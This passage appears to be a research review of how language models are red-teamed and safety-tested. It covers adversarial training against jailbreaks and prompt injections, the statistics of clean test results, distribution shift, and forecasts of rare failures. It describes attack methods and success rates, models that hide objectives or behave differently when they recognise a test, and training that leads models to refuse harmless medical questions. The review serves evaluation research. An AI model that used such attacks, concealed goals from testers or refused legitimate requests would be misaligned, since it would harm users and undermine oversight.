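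The second row is a poor test of training on known failures. The untreated targets already responded safely to 98.45% of this attacker's prompts, so only about 16 of the 1,024 training prompts were likely to cause a failure. The training still helped against some attackers, but inconsistently. It raised the Llama target's defence rate from 7% to 97% against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning with novelty rewards, but the Gemma target's rate against the same kind of attacker stayed at 33%. Training a model to refuse can evidently carry over to prompts that look nothing like the training set, but a developer could not have predicted from the data which of these two results to expect.

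Yun and colleagues emphasise a direct comparison between their method, Active Attacks, and the GFlowNet alone. After the Qwen target had trained on GFlowNet prompts, 31.28% of the Active Attacks prompts still succeeded, whereas only 0.07% of the GFlowNet prompts succeeded after it had trained on Active Attacks prompts. The 31.28% figure varied widely between the three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.52 points. Averaged over all four targets, the two rates are 28.14% and 0.24%, so the asymmetry doesn't depend on Qwen.

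Training on the prompts also protected models that were not used in the search. Yun and colleagues took prompts found against the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen target and used them to train nine other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Defence rates ranged from 97.49% to 99.35%, compared with 56.15% to 99.71% for training with GFlowNet prompts. The attacks in this test were also found against the small Qwen model, so nobody had searched for the larger models' own weaknesses.

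### What the defence rates leave out

All the attacks in these tests came from the six methods being compared, including the winning one. Every attacker started from the same small language model, and the examples in the paper are short, single questions. No person attacked the retrained targets, and no new attacker searched for failures in the final versions. The defence rate of 99.71% therefore applies to the kinds of prompt these attackers write.

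In the examples for the Qwen target, the Active Attacks prompts cover only six of the judge's eleven hazard categories. This is much better than the other methods, each of which has examples from only one category. But a test built from the Active Attacks prompts could show near-perfect protection even if the target still failed in the other five categories.

The variety of the prompts increased from round to round and levelled off after about five rounds. The plateau could mean that few failure modes were left, or that the remaining ones required prompts that a 1.5-billion-parameter attacker is unlikely to write.

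The same classifier, a version of Llama Guard, scored the search and judged the final results, so both miss any kind of harm it fails to recognise. It also raises false alarms. One of the successful attacks in the paper is a question about the treatment of choice for tetanus, which the classifier labelled as specialised advice. Training on prompts like this teaches the target model to refuse people who need medical information.

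Yun and colleagues checked for side effects with six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the Qwen target's scores barely changed. None of the six measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, so we can't tell how much of the asymmetry between 31.28% and 0.07% comes from better coverage of real failures and how much comes from the target learning to refuse more requests of every kind.

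### Attacks unlike the ones in training

A stricter test is to train a model against one family of attacks and then attack it with others. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced the test collection of the same name, reports such a test. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters against GCG, an attack that uses the target model's own gradients to optimise a string of text. They kept a pool of 180 attacks and continued to improve them against the model as it learned. One part of the training loss made the harmful answer less likely, another made a refusal more likely, and a third preserved ordinary conversation.

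They compared the result, called R2D2, with Zephyr 7B, a model built from the same base without this training. The comparison isn't exact, because the two models' training also differed in other ways. These are the attack success rates:

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, used in training | 69.4% | 6.3% |
| Plain request, no disguise | 67.8% | 15.0% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.5% | 13.7% |
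| PAP | 32.4% | 24.8% |
| PAIR | 59.1% | 47.8% |
| TAP | 67.8% | 61.9% |

In PAIR and TAP, a language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target model's replies. PAP uses persuasion and doesn't need those replies.

R2D2 did better than Zephyr against every attack, including those it had never trained on. Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because Zephyr complied with two-thirds of plain harmful requests. Comparing each attack on R2D2 with a plain request is more informative. Human-written jailbreaks succeeded no more often than plain requests, so the refusals R2D2 had learned from GCG also worked against them. But TAP raised the success rate from 15.0% for plain requests to 61.9%. On the simplest requests, which need no accompanying text, R2D2 complied with 1.3% of the plain versions and 78.6% of those rewritten by TAP.

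Damianakis and Psounis cite this experiment for the claim that such training protects least against attacks unlike the ones in the training set. The HarmBench team says much the same, and the TAP results fit the claim. But human-written jailbreaks don't look much like optimised strings either, and the protection carried over to them almost completely. Calling TAP "unlike" GCG after seeing the results is easy, but a developer would need a measure of similarity that predicts the results beforehand.

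The models in this experiment are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But few later experiments separate the attacks used in training from those used in testing as cleanly.

### Held-out prompt injections

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, held out whole families of prompt injections from training. Their target was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model acting as an agent in AgentDojo, a simulated environment with banking, travel and office tasks. They trained it on fixed attack templates and on attacks from RL-Hammer, a reinforcement-learning attacker. RL-Hammer's attacks mostly followed two templates.

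On one held-out family, the attack success rate went up after training, from 25.7% to 30.7%. Damianakis and Psounis cite this figure as evidence that a narrow training set leaves a model exposed. It is a real warning, but the average over all the unseen fixed attacks went down:

| Training | Success of unseen fixed attacks | Success of an adaptive attacker | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
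| None | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Attack examples | 19.6% | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| Attack examples with reasoning | 4.19% | 27.5% | 54.6% |

The adaptive attacker revises its injections after seeing how the target behaves. The researchers tested it on only 40 cases, which they chose because the model was vulnerable there, so the second and third columns aren't directly comparable. The difference between 40.0% and 27.5% is five cases.

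Training on attack examples alone also left the model completing a fifth fewer ordinary tasks. An agent that completes fewer tasks of any kind will also complete fewer of an attacker's tasks, so some of the fall in attack success from 33.3% to 19.6% may reflect lost ability. Lost ability doesn't explain the last row, where the target completed the user's task in 51.2% of attacked cases, up from 44.5% with no training, while the success rate of unseen fixed attacks fell to 4.19%.

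In the last row, the training examples included reasoning about whether the next action follows from what the user asked for. This check doesn't depend on having seen the attack before, because rewording an injection doesn't change the user's request. Similarly, the airline's model could look up the policy before stating any refund rule. That could protect against questions in an untranslated language and messages from people claiming to be staff, even if the training set contained only bereavement stories.

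He and colleagues then built RETA, a full method that combines this reasoning with reinforcement learning and a more varied set of attacks. Against six adaptive attackers, its average attack success rate was 2.92% on one target model and 3.75% on another, and no attacker reached 10%. This is the strongest result for generalisation among these experiments, because the attackers could adapt to the defence. However, this setting provides a trusted user request to check against, which is missing when the user is the attacker, as in a jailbreak.

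### Does variety in the training set help?

If a target model learns mainly from the kinds of attack in its training set, a more varied set should protect it better. This is hard to establish because varied sets often also contain more attacks, or more attacks that work. Lee and colleagues' comparison between GFlowNet prompts and known failures had this problem.

A 2026 study by Dabas and colleagues addresses part of this question. According to Damianakis and Psounis, who cite it, robustness to unseen jailbreaks improved as the training set covered more attack skills, with the size of the set held fixed. Damianakis and Psounis give no figures, so it's unclear how large the effect was or how different the unseen attacks were from the training ones. They designed their own AutoPI attacks to be varied, but they haven't trained a target model on them to test the idea.

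He and colleagues tested this directly. A language model described the strategy behind each attack, and an algorithm broke the descriptions into a small dictionary of reusable elements. One attacker earned a reward only for success, while another earned extra for strategies that its current dictionary explained badly. They divided each run into five phases, trained a fresh target on the attacks from each phase, and tested it on a held-out family.

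| Attacker's reward | Success of held-out attacks after first phase | After last phase |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Success and variety | 50.0% | 20.0% |

A comparison with a separate, fixed dictionary confirmed that the second attacker moved away from familiar strategies while the first moved closer to them. He and colleagues take the improvement from 50.0% to 20.0% as support for rewarding variety. The trend fits that claim, but the second attacker started from a much worse position, and its final result only equals what the first achieved in its first phase. This is weak evidence for rewarding variety, though the idea remains plausible on other grounds.

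### Why protection might or might not carry over

The best reason to expect some protection is that new attacks usually build on old techniques. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) sort 34 published attacks into seven types by how they work, and find that most rely on human-designed strategies that reuse fixed patterns. If future attacks recombine existing techniques, a model that has learned to resist each technique has a good chance of resisting them. Xu and colleagues call fine-tuning a durable defence because a model trained on carefully chosen data can resist a wide range of attacks without outside help.

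Different prompts may also succeed by disturbing the same process inside the model, in which case training could strengthen that process directly. *Steering Beyond the Support*, for example, proposes simulating the internal states that jailbreaks produce, without using any jailbreaks. This would avoid having to collect representative prompts, but the simulated states would still have to resemble those that real attacks cause.

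The argument against such protection is that an attacker can keep trying until something works, while a customer who runs into a failure by accident benefits from any fall in the average failure rate. Suppose an attacker has ten unseen attacks that succeed independently, each at the average rate in He and colleagues' table. The chance that at least one works is 98% against the untrained target. Training on attack examples cut the average success rate by two-fifths, but it lowers this chance only to 89%. Training with reasoning lowers it to 35%.

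Adaptive attacks have also weakened earlier claims that defences generalise. According to Damianakis and Psounis, SecAlign's developers trained the defence on two simple kinds of injection and reported that it was robust to stronger, unseen ones. Attackers who adapted to its successor, Meta-SecAlign, later succeeded at least 95% of the time. He et al. found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. Averaged over the defences they tested on the Qwen model, the best attack's success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones.

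Training can even create a weakness. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic reported that training Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise injections in tool output made early versions more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that a user pastes. Anthropic found the problem by testing for it, though one might have expected training on the first situation to help with the second, since the two look similar to a person.

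In every held-out test described here, researchers could withhold only attack families that somebody had already discovered. If those families have more in common with the training attacks than undiscovered ones do, the tests will overestimate how well training protects against unknown failures.

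## What does a test that finds no failures prove?

Suppose the airline finishes safety fine-tuning and sends its model 520 new test prompts, and the judge marks none of the responses as a failure. The model may have stopped inventing refund rules, or it may still invent them too rarely for a failure to appear in 520 responses. It may also fail often, but only on prompts unlike those in the test. We can calculate how rare failures would have to be on prompts like those in the test, but we can't infer from these results alone how the model responds to other kinds of prompt.

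### The rule of three

If the model fails on a fraction $p$ of prompts like these, the chance that $n$ independent prompts all pass is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a test of 520 prompts finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the model's failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. A model that fails more often than this would produce at least one failure in the test more than 95% of the time. Statisticians approximate the bound as $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts, and call this the *rule of three*. Kaur takes it from a 1983 medical journal article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand about what to conclude when no patient in a small trial has a bad reaction.

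*BioFirewall* (2026) gives a good example of how to report a test that finds no failures. Its developers built a tool to screen genetic-engineering requests and found that it refused none of 288 legitimate ones. They reported an upper bound of 1.03% on the rate of wrongful refusals, assuming the requests were independent, and didn't claim that the rate was zero.

The same formula gives the chance that a model with a known failure rate passes the whole test. Kaur calls this the probability of false certification:

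| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

### How much a clean result should change our minds

The upper bound isn't the probability that the model is safe. To get that, the airline has to say what it believed before the test. Suppose it thought the model was equally likely to fail once in 1,000 prompts, which it considers unsafe, or once in 2,000, which it considers acceptable. The unsafe model would pass all 520 prompts 59.4% of the time and the acceptable one 77.1% of the time. Kaur divides one probability by the other:

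$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n=\left(\frac{0.999}{0.9995}\right)^{520}\approx 0.77$$

Here $p_u$ is the unsafe rate and $p_s$ the acceptable one. The result is a *likelihood ratio*. We multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio to get the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 would be no evidence. With 0.77, the probability that the model is unsafe falls only from 50% to 44%.

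If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same 520 clean responses give a likelihood ratio of 0.073, and the probability of the 1% rate falls from 50% to 7%. A clean result is therefore strong evidence against failures common enough that we would expect the test to find some.

The number of prompts needed to reach a ratio of $\tau$ is approximately

$$n\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{p_u(1-r)}$$

where $r=p_s/p_u$. With $r=0.5$, halving the odds takes 138 prompts at an unsafe rate of 1%, and 1,386 at 0.1%. How small $\tau$ should be depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as costly as delaying a safe one, and the odds start out even, $\tau$ has to be 0.01. That takes 915 prompts at 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

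### Failures too rare for any benchmark

Given the largest number of prompts a tester can afford, $N_{\max}$, the same formula gives the lowest failure rate for which a clean result can reach $\tau$:

$$p_{\min}\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)}$$

Kaur sets $N_{\max}$ at 100,000 and requires only that the result halve the odds. The boundary is then a failure rate of about $1.4\times10^{-5}$, or one failure in 72,000 prompts. Below this rate, no benchmark within the budget is informative by her standard, even if every response is safe. Above it, the budget allows a large enough benchmark, and the tester can calculate the size needed in advance. A chatbot that fails at the boundary rate and answers a million prompts a day would produce about 14 failures daily.

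The choice of $r$ matters little, since comparing the unsafe model with one that never fails would only halve the boundary. The prompt budget matters much more, and 100,000 prompts is not many when a machine writes them. At a hundred queries per second, they take 17 minutes, and Perez and colleagues were already generating half a million in 2022. With ten million prompts, the boundary drops to one failure in 7 million. A clean benchmark is always uninformative below some failure rate, but Kaur's figure depends on her budget. Independent prompts that resemble real use are much harder to produce in these numbers.

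Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure in 520 prompts. If an unsafe model fails on one in 1,000 prompts and a safe one on one in 2,000, the failure is stronger evidence than the clean result, because it multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 1.54. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the clean result is stronger. A model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so seeing only one failure also favours the safer model.

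Reproducing a failure shows that the model is able to fail in that way, which a clean result can't rule out. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a section of an AI-safety textbook, treats this asymmetry as a fundamental problem for testing, since a test can confirm that a model has a capability but can't conclusively prove that it doesn't. Kaur agrees about capabilities but disagrees with people who conclude that clean results are nearly worthless, because a developer often wants to know how frequent a failure is rather than whether it is possible.

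Her paper is a single-author preprint from a security company, and it seems to have no published reply as of October 2026. She claims no new mathematics, and anyone can check the formulas with a calculator. The failure rates she puts into them are less certain, since few measured rates have been published for current models.

### Eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight collections of prompts that developers use for safety testing. If a model's true failure rate is 1%, a test needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of finding no failures below 5%. Seven of the eight collections are large enough. At a rate of 0.1%, the test needs 2,995 prompts, but the largest collection has only 2,100.

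Showing that one model is safer than another takes far more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. A tester would detect that drop 22.6% of the time with AdvBench and 18.7% with HarmBench. None of the eight benchmarks gives an 80% chance of detecting it, but four would if the failure rate dropped from 8% to 4%.

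These results depend only on each collection's size and the assumed rates, so they don't rank the collections by quality. The eight collections also measure different things. XSTest, the smallest, has 250 safe prompts and measures how often a model wrongly refuses them.

Published test results often lack the numbers these calculations need. Kaur looked at nine documents that developers released with their models between 2023 and 2025, and found only one result, in Anthropic's report on Claude 2, with both an exact count of failures and an exact number of trials. On 4 of 328 prompts, the model gave a response scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and didn't report how many of them scored as more harmful than the refusal. Readers therefore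 can't calculate the rate for single responses, which are what users receive.

### Near-copies and unreliable judges

The rule of three assumes that the prompts are independent. In the earlier example, with families of 25 near-copies and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts were equivalent to only 153 independent ones. Putting 153 into the rule of three would raise the upper bound from 0.57% to 2%.

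Kaur warns against that shortcut because the correction behind the 153, called the *design effect*, applies to the variance of an estimate and only roughly describes the chance of seeing no failures. She recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each family of prompts its own failure rate. With the same family size and correlation, its upper bound is about 1.2%. If the prompts in each family always passed or failed together, the test would amount to 21 trials and the bound would be 13%.

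Trials can also depend on each other because of how the tester runs them. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reports repeated runs of seven AI agents in which all the test cases shared one random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. The variance of the attack success rate was 1.7 times what independent cases would produce, compared with 0.9 times when each case had its own source of randomness. Removing near-copies from the prompts wouldn't have fixed the dependence caused by the shared seed.

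The judge affects the bound too. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected attack success rate as

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}]=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true failure rate, TPR the share of real failures that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of safe responses that it wrongly marks as failures. Since the last term can't be negative, $\alpha$ is at most the measured rate divided by TPR. The judge that Casper and colleagues trained recognised 44% of false statements. With a judge like that, a bound of 0.57% becomes 1.3%, and the bound of 1.2% for near-copies becomes 2.6%. For a kind of failure that the judge never recognises, TPR is zero and there is no bound.

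### From test prompts to real use

Even after these corrections, the bound on the failure rate applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur writes $Q$ for the distribution of test prompts and $P$ for the deployment distribution. She points out that a test that finds no failures under $Q$ puts no limit on the failure rate under $P$ unless we assume something that connects the two.

In the airline example, let $A$ be the set of questions in a language that the refund policy was never translated into. Suppose the model fails on every question in $A$ and on no others, and $A$ makes up one in 10,000 test prompts. The failure rate under $Q$ is then 0.01%, so the model passes a 520-prompt test 95% of the time, and the tester's upper bound of 0.57% is correct. But if the airline opens a route to a country where people speak that language, and questions in $A$ rise to 30% of all customer questions,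 the model's failure rate rises to 30%.

The gap can be as wide as we like, because $Q(A)$ can be close to zero while $P(A)$ is close to one. A larger test helps only if $Q(A)$ is above zero. For example, a model that fails only on prompts in other languages will pass a million test prompts in English.

One assumption that would connect the two distributions is that no prompt is more than $C$ times as likely in deployment as in the test. In that case

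$$\sum_x P(x)\,r(x)\;\le\;C\sum_x Q(x)\,r(x)$$

and the tester can multiply the upper bound by $C$. With $C=10$, 0.57% becomes 5.7%, which may still be useful. In the language example, $C$ is at least 3,000 and the bound is meaningless. A tester could keep $C$ near 1 by drawing test prompts at random from recent customer messages. That isn't possible before launch, and it stops working when customers change what they ask or somebody publishes a new trick. For AdvBench and HarmBench, Kaur's finding that the prompts differ measurably from ordinary queries is a reason not to take a small $C$ for granted.

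Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that better statistics can't get round this. Take one model that always fails on $A$ and another that never fails, and let them respond identically to everything else. Unless the test happens to include a prompt from $A$, the tester can't tell them apart, so any estimate of the deployment failure rate must be wrong for at least one of them. Averaged over the two models, the expected error is at least

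$$\frac{P(A)}{4}\,\bigl(1-Q(A)\bigr)^n$$

With the airline's numbers, that is 7 percentage points, whatever method the tester uses.

Srivastava also proves a much weaker theorem about testers who choose each prompt after seeing the previous responses. With failures on one in 10,000 prompts, it guarantees an error of only about 0.002 percentage points. The proof scatters the failures at random, so on average they are as rare in deployment as in testing. Real failures tend to cluster, so testers can use near misses to find them. The theorem therefore doesn't show that adaptive search fails on real models.

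This problem is especially hard to deal with when a model can recognise a test, because $A$ is then everything that doesn't look like a test. Even a careful tester will miss the model's failures, because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

### What a failed attack campaign is worth

Suppose an expert attacks the model with a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the previous responses, and finds no failures. Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial, because the prompts aren't independent and the expert may have used all of them on one idea that was never going to work. She therefore rejects using the rule of three to put an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate, since that would require a hundred independent trials. Another campaign adds a trial only if it starts again from nothing, with a different person or random seed.

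One trial can still be worth a lot. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a campaign finds a failure in an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the chance that it does so in an acceptable one, which may still fail occasionally or set off the judge by mistake. After $n$ independent campaigns without a failure, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

Kaur works through some invented values:

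| Success on unsafe models ($q_1$) | Success on acceptable models ($q_0$) | Failed campaigns | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 90% | any number | 1 |

In the top row, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to do the same if the unsafe rate were one in 1,000 and the acceptable rate half that. In the bottom row, a failed campaign is no evidence that the model is safe. The attacker's success rate on unsafe models is 90% in every row, so we can't judge from that rate alone how strong the evidence from a failed campaign is.

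To measure $q_1$, testers need a *positive control*, a model they know is unsafe. The airline could train a copy of its model to invent refund rules and count how often the campaign catches it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their procedures catch them.

The control needs a fair number of campaigns. If ten out of ten succeed, the miss rate could still be as high as 26%, by the formula behind the rule of three. At that rate, one failed campaign against the real model cuts the odds by at most a factor of four. Measuring $q_0$ is even harder, because it requires a model already known to be acceptable.

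A control also covers only the failure its makers put into it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a procedure with an estimated detection rate of 100% on one family of planted failures and notes that this doesn't establish its power to detect another family.

Repeating a campaign gives little evidence about failures that the attacker rarely tests for. Suppose the airline uses the fitted attacker from the four-mode example, which has only a 1% chance of writing even one staff message in 10,000 prompts, and that a campaign of this length catches a control with bereavement failures 90% of the time. Five campaigns that found no failures would be overwhelming evidence against bereavement failures like the control's, but they would reduce the odds of a staff-message failure by only about 5%. Changing the random seed doesn't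 help, because the attacker would still rarely write staff messages. The airline could discover this gap by building a control that fails on staff messages, but only if it had already thought of them.

### Comparing two attack success rates

Developers often claim only that a new model has a lower attack success rate than an old one, which is a weaker claim than safety. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for such comparisons. The two rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare (*conceptual coherence*), and the test must measure those quantities accurately (*measurement validity*). They liken violating the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

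Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch in how a well-known comparison measured two attacks on a Llama 2 model. It reported a success rate of 89% for one attack, based on the most harmful-looking of 392 responses to each request, and 31% for the other, based on a single response. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on this model, though with a different judge.

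A test lacks measurement validity if its prompts don't represent the harm it is supposed to measure. The same 160 requests were meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, but some asked for things as mild as tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. To get a clean result on such a collection, a model would have to refuse questions it should answer.

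They recommend that testers define the failure and the population of attacks before measuring anything, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each model. Their argument doesn't apply to red-teaming meant only to show that a failure exists, since one real example is enough.

### What regulators ask of these tests

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) compare 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks with what an independent tester can check. They accept that behavioural tests can support narrow claims, such as a limit on bias or the presence of a capability, but argue that these tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same results as a model without one. In Kaur's terms, $q_1$ equals $q_0$, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however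 long the test runs.

They rated 16 of the 21 as partly checkable and said three required access to the model that independent testers generally don't have. Singapore's AI Verify did best because it mostly makes claims that outsiders can test, such as robustness to specified inputs.

These ratings depend heavily on how Seth and Sankarapu read the laws, and they checked only four of the 21 against the primary legal text. California's SB-53, for instance, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish reports on how they assess catastrophic risks. Seth and Sankarapu infer that such a report is meaningful only if the developer can rule out hidden objectives, but they acknowledge that a developer can comply with the law without ruling them out. So some of the gap they describe is between the tests and what they think the law should require.

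They consider the counterargument that aviation and medicine also rely on probabilistic bounds from testing. They reply that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet. Neither is true of language models, so the possible gap between $Q$ and $P$ is larger.

Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. A *linear probe*, for example, is a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity instead of its responses. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while raising false alarms on 1% of honest ones. Probes could therefore distinguish two models that behave identically in a test. But researchers have to train and check a probe on examples of deception they already have, so its detection rate applies to similar deception. Seth and Sankarapu recognise that this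 approach could replace one fragile kind of evidence with another, and want several kinds of internal evidence to agree before anyone relies on them.

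## Can the failures nobody has found be estimated?

A test that finds no failures gives the airline an upper bound on its model's failure rate. To estimate the rate itself, testers need more than a list of passes. For example, they can measure how close the model came to failing on each prompt, or count how often the failures they found repeat. Every such estimate is an average over some distribution of prompts, so its value to the airline depends on whether customers and attackers will send prompts from that distribution.

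### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Two prompts can both pass a test even if one fails once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such differences to forecast failures that haven't happened yet. They call the probability that a prompt produces a given bad behaviour its *elicitation probability*. With a yes-or-no judge, this equals $r(x)$.

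The more prompts a model receives, the worse the worst of them is likely to be. Let $T(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches, which is roughly what we should expect from the worst of $n$ prompts. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that the share $S$ of prompts scoring above $\psi$ often follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale when $\psi$ is high:

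$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

The slope $a$ is negative. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ and converting back to probabilities gives

$$-\ln T(n)\approx e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

Suppose the worst of 100 test prompts has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$, and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-6}$. By this formula, the exponent shrinks to three quarters of its size each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The forecast is $10^{-4.5}$ for 10,000 prompts and about $10^{-3.4}$ for 100,000. For ten million prompts it is $10^{-1.9}$, so the worst prompt would fail about once in 79 tries, although no test prompt failed more than once in a million.

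Nobody can measure $10^{-8}$ by sampling responses. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability of one fixed harmful answer, or of a keyword in it, from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. They had a language model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous substances and put the questions to four of Anthropic's models. They then fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small sample and compared its forecasts with a much larger sample. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores. These are the average errors, in powers of ten:

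| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the worst prompt, 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the average error of 1.7 powers of ten covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The line underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

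Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they sampled at least 100 responses per question and checked for useful instructions. The average error for the worst prompt was only 0.17 powers of ten. The error was small partly because sampling 100 responses can reveal only fairly common failures, whose probabilities span a much narrower range.

The forecasts can help red-teamers choose between attacker models. Jones and colleagues used them to predict whether a cheap attacker or an expensive one would find the worse prompt for the same money. The predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more frequent winner. When the two attackers' results differed by more than a factor of a hundred, the predictions were right 79% of the time.

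All of this assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. That was true in the experiments on dangerous substances, because one language model wrote both sets of prompts from the same instruction. The forecast therefore describes how bad the worst prompt will get if that model keeps writing prompts without adapting its attack. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past usage or a small public trial, but they didn't test what happens when the distribution changes.

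### When the sample misses a mode

The forecast can also fail without any change in the distribution. Suppose one customer message in 10,000 comes from someone posing as airline staff. A sample of 1,000 messages has a 90% chance of containing none of these, but 100,000 messages will contain about ten. A line fitted to the worst bereavement stories in the sample can't predict how the model will respond to people posing as staff.

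Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analyse this error mathematically in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*. They find that fitting a line to the ten highest scores tends to overestimate the risk, which is the safer direction. But when the sample misses a rare and dangerous mode, the forecast can be far too low. In one of their examples, a language model has to keep a password secret. Most prompts use hand-written tricks, while a few contain text that an algorithm optimised to extract the password. The forecast was that the worst prompt would extract it with a probability of about 35%, but the actual figure was 93%.

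Their remedy is to train the target model so that such forecasts come true. They repeatedly split a pool of prompts at random into a small set and a large one, fit the line to the small set, and adjust the model to reduce the *forecastability loss*:

$$L=\sum_j w_j\,(\hat\psi_j-\psi_j)^2$$

Here $\psi_j$ is the score of the $j$-th worst prompt in the large set, $\hat\psi_j$ is the line's forecast for it, and the weights $w_j$ set how much each deployment size counts.

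A model can reduce this loss by becoming worse in a predictable way. In the password example, training with the plain loss raised the forecast to 97.8% and the actual probability to 98.3%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked every training signal that would have made a prompt more dangerous in their main experiments. With this restriction, the squared forecast error for the worst prompt fell by a factor of about 60 on a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Training the model directly against leaks reduced the error by a factor of less than 20. Both kinds of training made leaks about equally rare.

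The training pool contained optimised prompts aimed at other passwords, so the model had already trained on the rare mode that the forecast would otherwise have missed. This makes the method useful for a mode that testers know about but rarely sample. The experiment gives no reason to expect better forecasts for a mode missing from the pool.

### Sampling rare failures on purpose

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compare two ways of estimating probabilities that are too small to measure by ordinary sampling. *Importance sampling* draws prompts from a distribution $q$ that produces many failures, then corrects for having done so:

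$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{failure}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x\text{ fails}]\right]$$

Suppose staff messages make up one in a million prompts under $p$ and half of all prompts under $q$, with the same mix of wordings in both. Each staff message drawn from $q$ then gets a weight of two in a million. If the airline draws 1,000 prompts from $q$ and the model fails on 400 staff messages, the estimated rate of such failures under $p$ is 400 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or 0.8 in a million. At that rate, sampling from $p$ would take 1.25 million prompts on average to find one.

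Like the reweighting of known failures, this formula leaves out any kind of failure that $q$ never produces. If $q$ produces a kind very rarely, the formula is still correct on average, but a typical estimate is too low. In the earlier example with two prompts, $Z$ was 1.2, and 0.3 of that came from a staff message that the attacker wrote once in a million prompts. A tester can estimate $Z$ by averaging each prompt's weight divided by the attacker's probability of writing it. With 10,000 prompts, the tester has a 99% chance of seeing no staff message and estimating 0.9. Repeat runs would usually give 0.9 too, so agreement between them isn't evidence that the estimate is right.

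Wu and Hilton's second approach, *activation extrapolation*, doesn't need to find any failures. The best version they tested works in three steps:

1. Run the model on $n$ random prompts and record its internal activity just before it chooses an output.
2. Split each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the prompts.
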